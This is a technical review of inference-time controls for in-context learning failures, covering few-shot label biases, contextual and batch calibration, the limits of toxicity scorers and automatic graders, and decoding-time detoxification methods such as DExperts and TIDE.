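# Controlling failures of in-context learning: inference-time detection and containment of toxic and wrong outputs

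## Few-shot prompting, its failures, and the parts of an inference-time control

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task or pattern from the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, if a prompt includes a few correctly labeled restaurant reviews, the model can usually label new ones. But it also tends to follow the pattern when the labels are wrong or the text is abusive. An inference-time control is any measure that detects, changes or blocks the resulting bad output while the model is running, without retraining it. These controls range from filtering the finished answer to making small adjustments to the probability of each word.

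### From logits to a few-shot answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

so only the differences between logits matter. Suppose that "Positive" and "Negative" are the only serious candidates. If the logit of "Positive" is one unit higher, the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27; with a lead of three units they are 0.95 and 0.05. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the model computes a new set of logits. Everything already on the page feeds into the next choice, including the model's own earlier words.

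Here is a small prompt for sorting sentences by sentiment:

> Sentence: The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Sentence: I would happily go back tomorrow. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Sentence: The room was small but spotless. Sentiment:

The two completed lines are demonstrations, which are worked examples of an input with its answer. *Structured Prompting* (2022) describes this template and the usual way to get an answer from it, which is to choose the permitted label that the model gives the highest probability. Prompting with a few demonstrations is called few-shot prompting. A prompt that has an instruction but no demonstrations ("Say whether this sentence is positive or negative") is zero-shot.

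*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made these terms standard and introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Until then, adapting a model to a new task had usually meant retraining it on thousands of labelled examples. The paper's few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit.

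### Why the same imitation helps and harms

Part of the explanation lies in attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is about to predict. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies one kind, the induction head, in detail. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text and A occurs again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises B's logit, which makes B more likely to come next. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text about Michael Jordan, in which the next "Michael" should lead to "Jordan" and not to "Jackson". The rule works whatever A and B are, so an induction head can extend patterns that never occurred in training, but it will also extend false ones.

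Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, though their causal evidence was strong only for small models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that few-shot accuracy fell mainly from the loss of function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task the demonstrations share. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the leading function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. I doubt the dispute matters much for controlling failures, because neither account, whether of copying tokens or of inferring a task, includes a step that compares the demonstrations with the facts.

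Few people now write demonstrations by hand for everyday requests, since current models follow plain instructions. But other text in the context can act as a demonstration, even though nobody chose it as an example of good work. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026), a developer guide from Anthropic, lists tool results, the model's own reasoning and user messages as text that accumulates when agents work through long tasks by calling tools. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small example. Under one of the prompts tested, once a model playing the controller had replied with a bare "Acknowledgment", that reply entered its context and made another one more likely.

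*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by planting wrong answers in either the user's message or what looked like the model's own earlier turns. Three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, were tested on 43 spatial reasoning problems. Their accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested the wrong answer and by 37% when it appeared in the history. Seven small open models were also given four-option science questions, with a randomly chosen wrong option repeated ten times in the history. The planted option then made up between 75% and 99% of the models' wrong answers, compared with the 33% expected from choosing among the wrong options at random.

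Susceptibility varies a good deal between models. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), one model answered 41 of 46 questions correctly in a fresh conversation, but only 16 after a history in which it had come to accept false claims. In both cases, the final message told it to disregard any prior claims. Two other models each answered only two fewer questions correctly in the same test.

### Scoring toxic text and wrong answers

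Toxic text and wrong answers need different measurements. Researchers have usually measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores short texts from 0 to 1. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. Researchers often count a text as toxic if it scores at least 0.7. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found little justification for that cutoff. A score of 0.7 expresses the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are. It does not measure how many readers would object or how serious the insult is.

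Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that the classifier over-flags African-American English and text that merely names an identity (an early version scored "I am a gay man" as toxic), but misses hatred that a reader needs background knowledge to recognise. One abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared the scores with people's ratings and found that the two diverged more as the score rose, which is a problem for anyone using a threshold as high as 0.7.

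Scores from different years are not comparable either. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without a public change log, and a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts as toxic in RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to repeat the older measurements.

Automatic graders can mark correct answers wrong, even with the reference answer that a benchmark usually supplies. The simplest grader accepts only an exact match, so it rejects correct answers written in other words or another notation. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic grader that gave a model no credit for the rope tension P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as (√6/18)P, which is equal. Physicists on the project re-examined 152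 questions, drawn from three benchmarks, on which graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. They traced 148 of the failures to the grader or to a defective question, and four to the model. This result partly reflects the model's strength, because when a model makes few real errors, most of the errors a grader reports will be grading mistakes.

A second language model can act as judge instead. Whether it tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends on the judge and the task. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers, rejected a correct answer in 10.8% of cases, and accepted a wrong one in 0.9%. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted.

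A panel of judges helps less than one would hope because the judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three judges on 92 health-related items that another judge had got wrong. The three repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% if their errors had been independent.

Researchers still check other measures against human judgment, but people disagree too. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had two annotators look up the facts behind 400 answers, and a third had to settle 44 disagreements.

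### Signal, threshold and fallback

Most inference-time controls have three parts. The signal is the number the control reads, such as a toxicity score. The threshold is the value at which the control acts. The fallback is what the system does then: refuse, answer without the demonstrations, or ask a person.

For example, an online shop might use an AI assistant to answer complaints. The assistant's prompt contains the current returns policy (30 days), four past replies as demonstrations, and the conversation so far. One of the past replies was written when the shop allowed returns for 60 days, and another is an employee's sarcastic answer to a rude customer. A customer now writes that a kettle broke after 40 days and that the staff are idiots. The assistant might promise a refund the shop no longer gives, or it might insult the customer back.

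A control can act on the prompt, before the model produces anything. A program compares each demonstration with the current policy and counts the conflicts. The threshold is one conflict, and the fallback is to drop either the conflicting demonstration or all four, which leaves a zero-shot prompt. This check takes little compute and catches the outdated refund period, but it misses the sarcastic reply because that reply contradicts no policy.

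Inside the model, the control can read a hidden state, the list of numbers a layer uses to represent the text so far. Engineers train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from those numbers the probability that the reply is turning hostile. If the estimate passes a threshold such as 0.5, the system stops and starts again without the sarcastic demonstration. To do this, the shop needs access to the model's internals, which many companies that rent a model do not have.

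The control changes the logits at each token. If the reply so far is "Perhaps if you had read the instructions, you", a second scorer rates the possible next words by how likely they are to lead to an insult, and the control lowers the logits of the worst-rated words. In the earlier example with two candidates, subtracting three from the leading logit would cut its probability from 0.73 to 0.12. Some controls of this type have no sharp threshold and shift every choice a little.

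The last step is to check the finished answer. A toxicity classifier scores it 0.08, far below the threshold of 0.7, and lets it through. The reply is courteous and promises a refund under the 60-day rule. If the prompt check had failed to remove the old demonstration, a false refund period would now reach the customer, because a toxicity score doesn't measure whether the period is correct. The shop therefore also has the model write five replies and passes the case to an employee if the refund periods in them differ. This check misses the error if the model copies "60 days" all five times. Nam and colleagues observed this kind of agreement on wrong answers in several small models. With ten planted mistakes in the history, Gemma-2-9B's answers to a set of science questions no longer varied across 50 attempts at each question.

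*Securing Reliability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2024), an overview of ways to make in-context learning more dependable, groups methods by purpose, but its examples act at most of these points. They include choosing better demonstrations, detecting hallucinations (confident fabrications) from the model's internal activity, correcting skewed output probabilities, and running code to verify each step of a mathematical answer. Guard classifiers, which detect text that breaks a content policy, usually run on the prompt or the finished answer.

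A control can make two mistakes wherever it acts. A false alarm is acting on an acceptable output, and a missed detection is letting a bad one through. Feng and colleagues provide counts for 141 answers to factual questions, of which people judged 115 correct and 26 wrong. A control could use closeness to a reference answer as its signal and block any answer that is not close enough. The top and bottom rows follow from the totals.

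| Answers that the control lets through | False alarms (of 115 correct) | Missed detections (of 26 wrong) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 0 | 26 |
| Those that contain a reference answer | 19 | 2 |
| Those that match a reference answer exactly | 48 | 0 |
| None | 115 | 0 |

A deployed system has no reference answers, so it must rely on a less direct signal, but the trade-off is the same. Moving from the second row to the third stops two more wrong answers and blocks 29 more correct ones. On this mix of answers, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if a wrong answer that gets through does at least 14.5 times as much harm as a needless block. If only one answer in a hundred were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, the figure would be about 325. Two wrong answers are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but in general, a strict threshold causes more false alarms for each failure it stops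 when failures are rarer.

Developers normally choose a threshold using a calibration set of labelled examples, and some methods add a statistical bound on the remaining risk. The labels matter as much as the method. Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose rules for converting a model's stated confidence into a probability of being correct. The system would accept an answer only if that probability was above a threshold. The chosen rules beat the raw stated confidence when judged by exact-match labels, but did worse when judged by human labels. Under human labels, at a threshold of 0.8, they accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only 7.8 more wrong ones. When the team repeated the procedure on 255 new questions, the overall disadvantage under human labels shrank to about a sixth of its size, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

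## Correcting a few-shot classifier that favours one answer

Some few-shot classifiers give one label too much probability whatever the input. If the excess is about the same for every input, an engineer can measure it once and remove it from all later answers. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced the best-known method, contextual calibration, in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), after seeing how much GPT-3's accuracy depended on how the prompt was arranged.

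Their starkest result comes from a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters and SST-2, a test set of sentences from film reviews, half positive and half negative. They drew ten sets of four demonstrations and tried each set in all 24 possible orders. Reordering the same four demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. With only two demonstrations, the model got 88.5% right when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

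### Three sources of bias

Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to predict the label that occurs most often among the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues measured it on LAMA, a test in which the model completes factual sentences such as "Khalid Karami was born in". Given four completed sentences as demonstrations, the model repeated one of their four answers 50.2% of the time, when the correct rate of repetition was 24.7%. This bias also explains how one demonstration can be worse than none. On DBPedia, which involves sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, accuracy dropped from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model kept repeating the only label in the prompt.

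Recency bias is the tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the bias toward the most frequent label. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of the SST-2 sentences Negative. On LAMA, it overused the answer from the first demonstration by 8.5 percentage points and the answer from the fourth by 16.1.

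Common-token bias is a model's tendency to choose words that are frequent in its training data. DBPedia has equal numbers of entries on each topic, but GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 topics, GPT-3 tended to choose a label more often if the word was more common on the web, with a correlation of 0.67.

Later evidence gives less support to the third explanation. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied cases in which a model gives the same label to nearly every input, using five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and 20 pairs of label words. In 14 of these cases, one word of the pair was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, but the model favoured the more common word in only seven. The first two biases do not always hold either. With some pairs, adding a demonstration that put one label both last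 and in the majority moved the answers toward the other label. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict from the prompt, so correcting it requires measuring it.

### Dividing by the answer to "N/A"

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the three biases usually add up to a simple shift. On one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability for good and bad reviews alike, but the good ones still scored higher. Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made the classifier 94% accurate. Finding that cutoff directly takes labelled examples, which a few-shot user may not have. Contextual calibration estimates the shift without any:

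1. Keep the template and demonstrations exactly as they are, and put "N/A" where the test input would go.
2. Read the probability of each label and rescale these so that they add up to 1. An unbiased model would give every label the same probability, since "N/A" holds no evidence for any of them.
3. For each real input, read the label probabilities in the same way, divide each one by the label's "N/A" probability, and choose the label with the largest result.

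If C stands for the template and demonstrations and x for the input, the chosen label is the y that maximises

p(y | x, C) / p(y | "N/A", C)

With "Subpar acting" (Negative) and "Beautiful film" (Positive) as the demonstrations, GPT-3 scored "N/A" as 61.8% Positive and 38.2% Negative. Suppose it then scores a real review as 60% Positive. Dividing each label's score by its "N/A" score gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for Negative. The answer changes to Negative because the model gave the review a slightly lower Positive score than it gave "N/A". With two labels, the correction is equivalent to raising the cutoff for Positive from 50% to 61.8%.

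"Calibration" here refers to zeroing a weighing scale before use. This is unrelated to the word's more usual meaning, that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three blank inputs: "N/A", a placeholder for a masked word, and an empty string. With one demonstration on SST-2, this average raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.0%. The choice of blank input matters somewhat, since "the" alone gave 69.1% and "the man." alone gave 79.4%.

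The table shows their accuracy with four demonstrations in the prompt. Each figure is the mean over five random sets of demonstrations, followed by the standard deviation.

| Task | 2.7B, before | 2.7B, after | 175B, before | 175B, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film-review sentiment (2 labels) | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 79.9 ± 7.8 | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| News topic (4 labels) | 43.3 ± 8.3 | 71.1 ± 8.5 | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
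| Type of question (6 labels) | 25.8 ± 11.5 | 38.6 ± 13.2 | 60.2 ± 7.6 | 69.7 ± 1.4 |
| Encyclopedia topic (14 labels) | 61.0 ± 12.8 | 66.0 ± 7.5 | 84.6 ± 5.8 | 86.9 ± 4.0 |
| Whether one text implies another (CB, 3 labels) | 43.5 ± 11.9 | 54.2 ± 4.7 | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE, 2 labels) | 44.0 ± 1.4 | 54.5 ± 4.7 | 58.7 ± 11.9 | 60.4 ± 8.1 |
| Completing facts (LAMA) | 35.8 ± 3.8 | 37.4 ± 3.4 | 62.0 ± 2.4 | 61.8 ± 2.9 |

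The correction raised mean accuracy on all six classification tasks at both model sizes. It lowered the standard deviation on all six tasks for the larger model, but on only three for the smaller one. The larger model had little bias to remove on sentiment classification. With no demonstrations, however, the correction cut the accuracy of the older GPT-2 on the three-label implication task from 44.6% to 17.9%.

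### Errors that a fixed correction leaves in place

The correction depends on the prompt, not on the input. With two labels, it can only move the cutoff, so it can't change which of two reviews scores as more positive. If a sarcastic negative review scores 80% Positive and a lukewarm recommendation scores 70%, no cutoff classifies both correctly. The correction also doesn't detect false demonstrations. A prompt with every label swapped can still give "N/A" 50% for each label, in which case the correction changes nothing.

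The correction also needs a list of possible answers. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that calibration methods compare probabilities across a known set of labels, and a toxic paragraph or an invented refund policy doesn't come from such a set. Zhao and colleagues did apply the correction to short generated answers, such as airline names, by adjusting only the first token. This worked because the first token almost determined the rest of the answer. Labels of several tokens need an extra step. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts each label's probability for its length before applying the correction.

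### Using real inputs in place of "N/A"

Sometimes "N/A" isn't neutral. In the QNLI test, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, and the model leans toward yes. Contextual calibration then corrects for a bias that real inputs don't produce. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that contextual calibration cut QNLI accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9% for PaLM 2-S, the smallest of the three Google language models they tested.

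Their replacement drops the blank and takes the average over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs. For each label, the system averages the log-probability over the batch and subtracts that average from the label's log-probability on each input:

corrected score of y for x = log p(y | x, C) − (1/M) Σ_i log p(y | x_i, C)

where x_1 to x_M are the inputs in the batch. Suppose that the logit of "Positive" leads that of "Negative" by 3.0, 2.6, 0.9 and 0.7 on four reviews. The uncorrected classifier calls all four positive. The average lead is 1.8, and subtracting it leaves 1.2, 0.8, −0.9 and −1.1, which makes two positive and two negative.

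Batch calibration needs no extra calls to the model, and Zhou and colleagues got good results with about ten unlabelled inputs. With it, PaLM 2-S reached 82.5% accuracy on QNLI. Over 13 tasks, with one demonstration per label, the model's mean accuracy was 66.2% uncorrected, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. The larger PaLM 2-L scored 75.2%, 77.8% and 81.1%, in the same order. Batch calibration did not improve accuracy on every task, and PaLM 2-L lost about three points on each of two paraphrase-detection tests.

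Batch calibration assumes that the batch contains a reasonable mix of labels. If the four reviews above had all been good, with leads of 3.0, 2.6, 2.8 and 2.4, subtracting the average of 2.7 would have turned two of them negative. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested this on 52 tasks by removing examples until one label made up 90% of each. Before the change, batch calibration had an average rank of 2.6 among five methods (1 is best), against 2.9 for plain few-shot prompting. Afterwards, batch calibration fell to 3.2 and plain prompting improved to 2.7. This is a serious problem for safety uses, where most inputs are harmless. If only one message in a hundred were abusive, a filter calibrated this way would start flagging polite ones, because subtracting the average pushes the labels towards an even split.

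A batch with known labels avoids this problem. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) takes the averages from about 100 labelled questions, with equal numbers for each answer. The same correction can then be applied to traffic with any mix of answers, but someone has to label the questions first. Corrections often transferred poorly. When moved to a different prompt format, a correction kept at least 80% of both its accuracy gain and its bias reduction in only 10.4% of cases. The success rate was also 10.4% between models, and 21.9% between datasets. Anyone who edits the prompt therefore has to measure the bias again.

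The label-collapse experiments provide the most direct comparison on recent models. Guo and Yuan had one of the five models, Qwen3.5-9B, label equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. With four or more demonstrations, in any order, it answered "safe" at most 3% of the time. Such a classifier scores about 50% on a balanced test, and accuracy alone doesn't show that it is ignoring its input.

Guo and Yuan then tried the corrections on 45 collapsed combinations of model and label words, each with eight demonstrations. Contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration rebalanced the labels in all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36, because the scores in the other nine held no information about the input after the average was removed. Checking only whether both labels appeared about equally often would have missed those nine failures.

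### Order and format in newer models

The order of demonstrations now seems to matter much less than it did for GPT-3. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, and 14 open models of up to 27 billion parameters, but not the full-size GPT-5. They used ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. Reordering a set changed accuracy by a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on average, nearly as much as replacing the demonstrations did (2.3 points). For GPT-5 nano, the standard deviation from reordering was 2.3 points. If its accuracy varies roughly normally, the best and worst of ten orders would differ by about seven points. This is much less than the 39 points in the SST-2 example, though that was an extreme case on a different task.

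Many applications can avoid the problem by leaving out demonstrations. Most models' accuracy on the medical cases in *LiveClin* (2026) changed by no more than 0.8% whether the prompt had zero, one or three demonstrations.

The order of inputs still matters a great deal when a model has to add up evidence from many of them. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models 2,000 short items as inputs, not demonstrations. There were 1,100 of one kind and 900 of another, and the models had to say which kind was more common. For every model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model earlier in 2026, accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst order. Most models did best when the majority came first, the reverse of recency bias. Subtracting a fixed amount per label would not help, because the favoured answer changes with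 the order of the items.

The evidence on how much format matters is conflicting. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the demonstrations, trying 30 characters on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". But most separators made little difference to GPT-4o. Its mean over all the characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of that variance.

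Some apparent sensitivity to prompt format comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same science questions in 12 templates. Under a common automatic method, which picks the option with the highest probability, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. When a second model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell from 28 points to 0.5. This is reassuring for a chatbot whose answers a person will read, but much less so for a classifier, because the rest of the system uses its label probabilities.

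Larger models are also less sensitive to prompt format, at least for ordinary changes of spacing, capitals and punctuation. Across ten tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues found an average gap between the best and worst format of 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 3.2 for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3. On individual tasks, the two large models could still vary by 8 to 10 points.

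Batch calibration is still worth using on small open models that act as classifiers. It raised average accuracy on all eight open models that Seleznyov and colleagues tested, and significantly narrowed the gap between formats on six. The gain is largest for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In Bhatt and Ivanova's comparison, batch calibration added an average of 6.5 points over ten datasets to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 1.3 to the instruction-tuned version. There is little reason left to use contextual calibration, which lowered the base model's score by between 9.5 and 14 points on four-choice questions.

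The case for both corrections is weaker for large commercial models. These models have less bias to remove, and many providers do not supply the logits that the corrections need. Seleznyov and colleagues tried a substitute that needs only the model's answers. They asked the model each question in several formats and took the most common answer. This cut the average gap from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, but each extra format requires another call to the model.

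## Steering word choice away from toxic text

An insult can use almost any words, most of them harmless elsewhere, so a control has to influence the model's word choices as it writes. The corrections for biased labels can't remove toxic text because they rely on a fixed list of answers. Most researchers test toxicity controls on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020).

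### Toxic continuations of harmless prompts

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API to score the toxicity of sentences from a large collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, because a random sample would have contained few toxic ones. Then they cut each sentence in half, scored the halves separately, and used the first half as a prompt. This gave about 100,000 prompts, averaging 12 tokens. About 22,000 of the prompts scored at least 0.5, their cutoff for toxic text.

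In the test, the model continues each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens, and the highest of the 25 toxicity scores is recorded. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of these highest scores over all prompts. If 24 continuations score 0.05 and one scores 0.90, the prompt counts as 0.90. A second measure, the toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

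On harmless prompts, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 50%. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 87%. Both measures are based on the worst of 25 continuations, so they make toxic text seem more common than it is. If all harmless prompts were equally risky, a toxicity probability of 50% would mean that only 2.7% of individual continuations were toxic, since 1 − (1 − 0.027)^25 ≈ 0.50. That rate is still high for a public service. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a Google language model, describes even one toxic suggestion in 100 as very problematic for applications.

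The same report found that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompt. In the original human-written sentences, however, the toxicity scores of the two halves had a slightly negative correlation (−0.08), because the toxic part usually fell in only one half. Gehman and colleagues' sampling probably accounts for some of that pattern, but the models' behaviour fits the imitation seen in few-shot prompting.

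Some prompts with no toxic words also drew very toxic continuations from every model. These prompts tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) proposes finding such triggers by masking parts of the prompt and seeing which changes make toxic output less likely.

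Banning offensive words does little to reduce toxicity. When Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero, GPT-2's toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell only from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic text reduced it to 23%, but that requires changing the model's weights.

### Adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steer a model with two other language models, which can be smaller than the one they control. They made both by training copies of GPT-2 on online comments that people had labelled. The expert learned from about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic, and the anti-expert from about 160,000 that at least half the annotators had. At each token, all three models read the text so far, and the system combines their logits:

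adjusted logit = z + α (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is the logit from the main model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and Liu and colleagues used 2.0. A word's logit rises if the expert scores the word higher than the anti-expert does, falls if the expert scores it lower, and stays the same if the scores are equal.

One of their examples is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose the only candidates for the next word are "her" and "his" (as in "his coat"). The logits below are invented.

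| | "her" | "his" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main model, z | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Expert, z⁺ | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Anti-expert, z⁻ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Difference, z⁺ − z⁻ | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Adjusted logit, with α = 2 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Probability before | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Probability after | 0.12 | 0.88 |

No list of banned words would help here, because "her" is a problem only for what is likely to follow it.

Before making the adjustment, the system keeps only the main model's most likely words, which together hold 90% of the probability. Otherwise, it could choose a word that makes no sense in the sentence because the expert gives that word a much higher probability than the anti-expert does.

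Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts and 25 continuations of each. They measured fluency by perplexity under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, with lower perplexity meaning that the model assigned the text a higher probability. They measured diversity as the number of distinct three-token sequences in the continuations divided by the length of the text. GeDi, one of the comparison methods, uses a small model to estimate how likely each possible next token is to make the text toxic.

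| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.83 |
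| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The expert was not much less toxic than GPT-2 when it wrote alone, so most of the benefit comes from the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert. Both have learned the style of online comments, and subtracting one from the other largely cancels out that style. Without the expert, the system also penalises words just for being typical of comments, which probably explains the worse fluency and diversity in the anti-expert-only row.

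The method needs little training data and only limited access to the model being steered. An expert and anti-expert trained on only about 650 comments each reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. Liu and colleagues also steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which gave them only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and the toxicity probability fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

Human raters saw a smaller difference. They found DExperts' text less toxic than GPT-2's 10% more often than the reverse, and equally fluent. This is consistent with the table, which reports the worst of 25 continuations, because the raters compared continuations picked at random, most of which would have been harmless with either method.

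Other methods of this kind can damage the text much more. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model*, measured a perplexity of 5.6 for GPT-2's normal output, 29.0 with GeDi and 69.3 with CriticControl. They attribute this to intervening at every token. Their own system generates several candidate texts in parallel and rejects any that are too similar to a stored set of toxic examples. If it rejects all the candidates, it goes back to the previous check and tries again. It does not change the probabilities of the remaining candidates, and it checks less often when they are far from the toxic examples. They report an average toxicity score 29.7% lower than the best competing method's, with fluency close to normal.

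Fluency measured over all text can hide damage to some kinds of text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that detoxification made models worse at handling African-American English and text that mentions minority groups, and traced the problem to false associations in the toxicity datasets. The DExperts formula shows how this could happen. Suppose annotators wrongly marked many comments in a dialect as toxic, so the anti-expert gives a harmless dialect word a logit 0.5 higher than the expert does. With α = 2, DExperts lowers the word's logit by 1 each time it could appear, which cuts its odds against any unaffected word by 63%.

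A possible remedy is to have members of the affected group label the training comments. This would be affordable, since about 650 comments can be enough to reduce toxicity. Tests on the group's own language are needed to find out whether it would also remove the bias.

Another objection is that the same tool often trains and grades these systems. DExperts was trained on labels from human annotators, although Hartmann and colleagues include it among the methods trained on Perspective API's scores. But the labeled comments came from a competition run by Jigsaw, which also built Perspective API, so DExperts and the scorer may still share some mistakes.

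### Changing the prompt's embeddings

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, leave the logits alone and adjust the model's input. A language model first converts each token of the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). Their method, TIDE, searches for small changes to these numbers that make the continuation less toxic:

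1. Generate a continuation and score it with Perspective API. Stop if the score is below 0.5.
2. Make several copies of the embeddings (8 for most models, 16 for Llama), add different random noise to each, and generate and score a continuation from every copy.
3. Estimate the gradient, the direction in which toxicity rises fastest, and move the embeddings a fixed distance the opposite way. If they end up too far from the original, pull them back.
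4. Repeat up to ten times.

If X stands for the embeddings, Φ(X) for the toxicity score of the continuation, U_i for the i-th set of random noise, μ for its scale and N for the number of copies, then the estimated gradient is

g = (1/N) Σ_i [(Φ(X + μU_i) − Φ(X)) / μ] U_i

As an invented example with two copies, suppose the original continuation scores 0.6, the first set of noise raises the score to 0.8, and the second lowers it to 0.5. The embeddings then move away from the first set and toward the second, with the first weighted twice as heavily because it changed the score twice as much. TIDE needs no access to the internals of the model or the scorer. The changes are so small that converting the final embeddings back into tokens always gave the original prompt.

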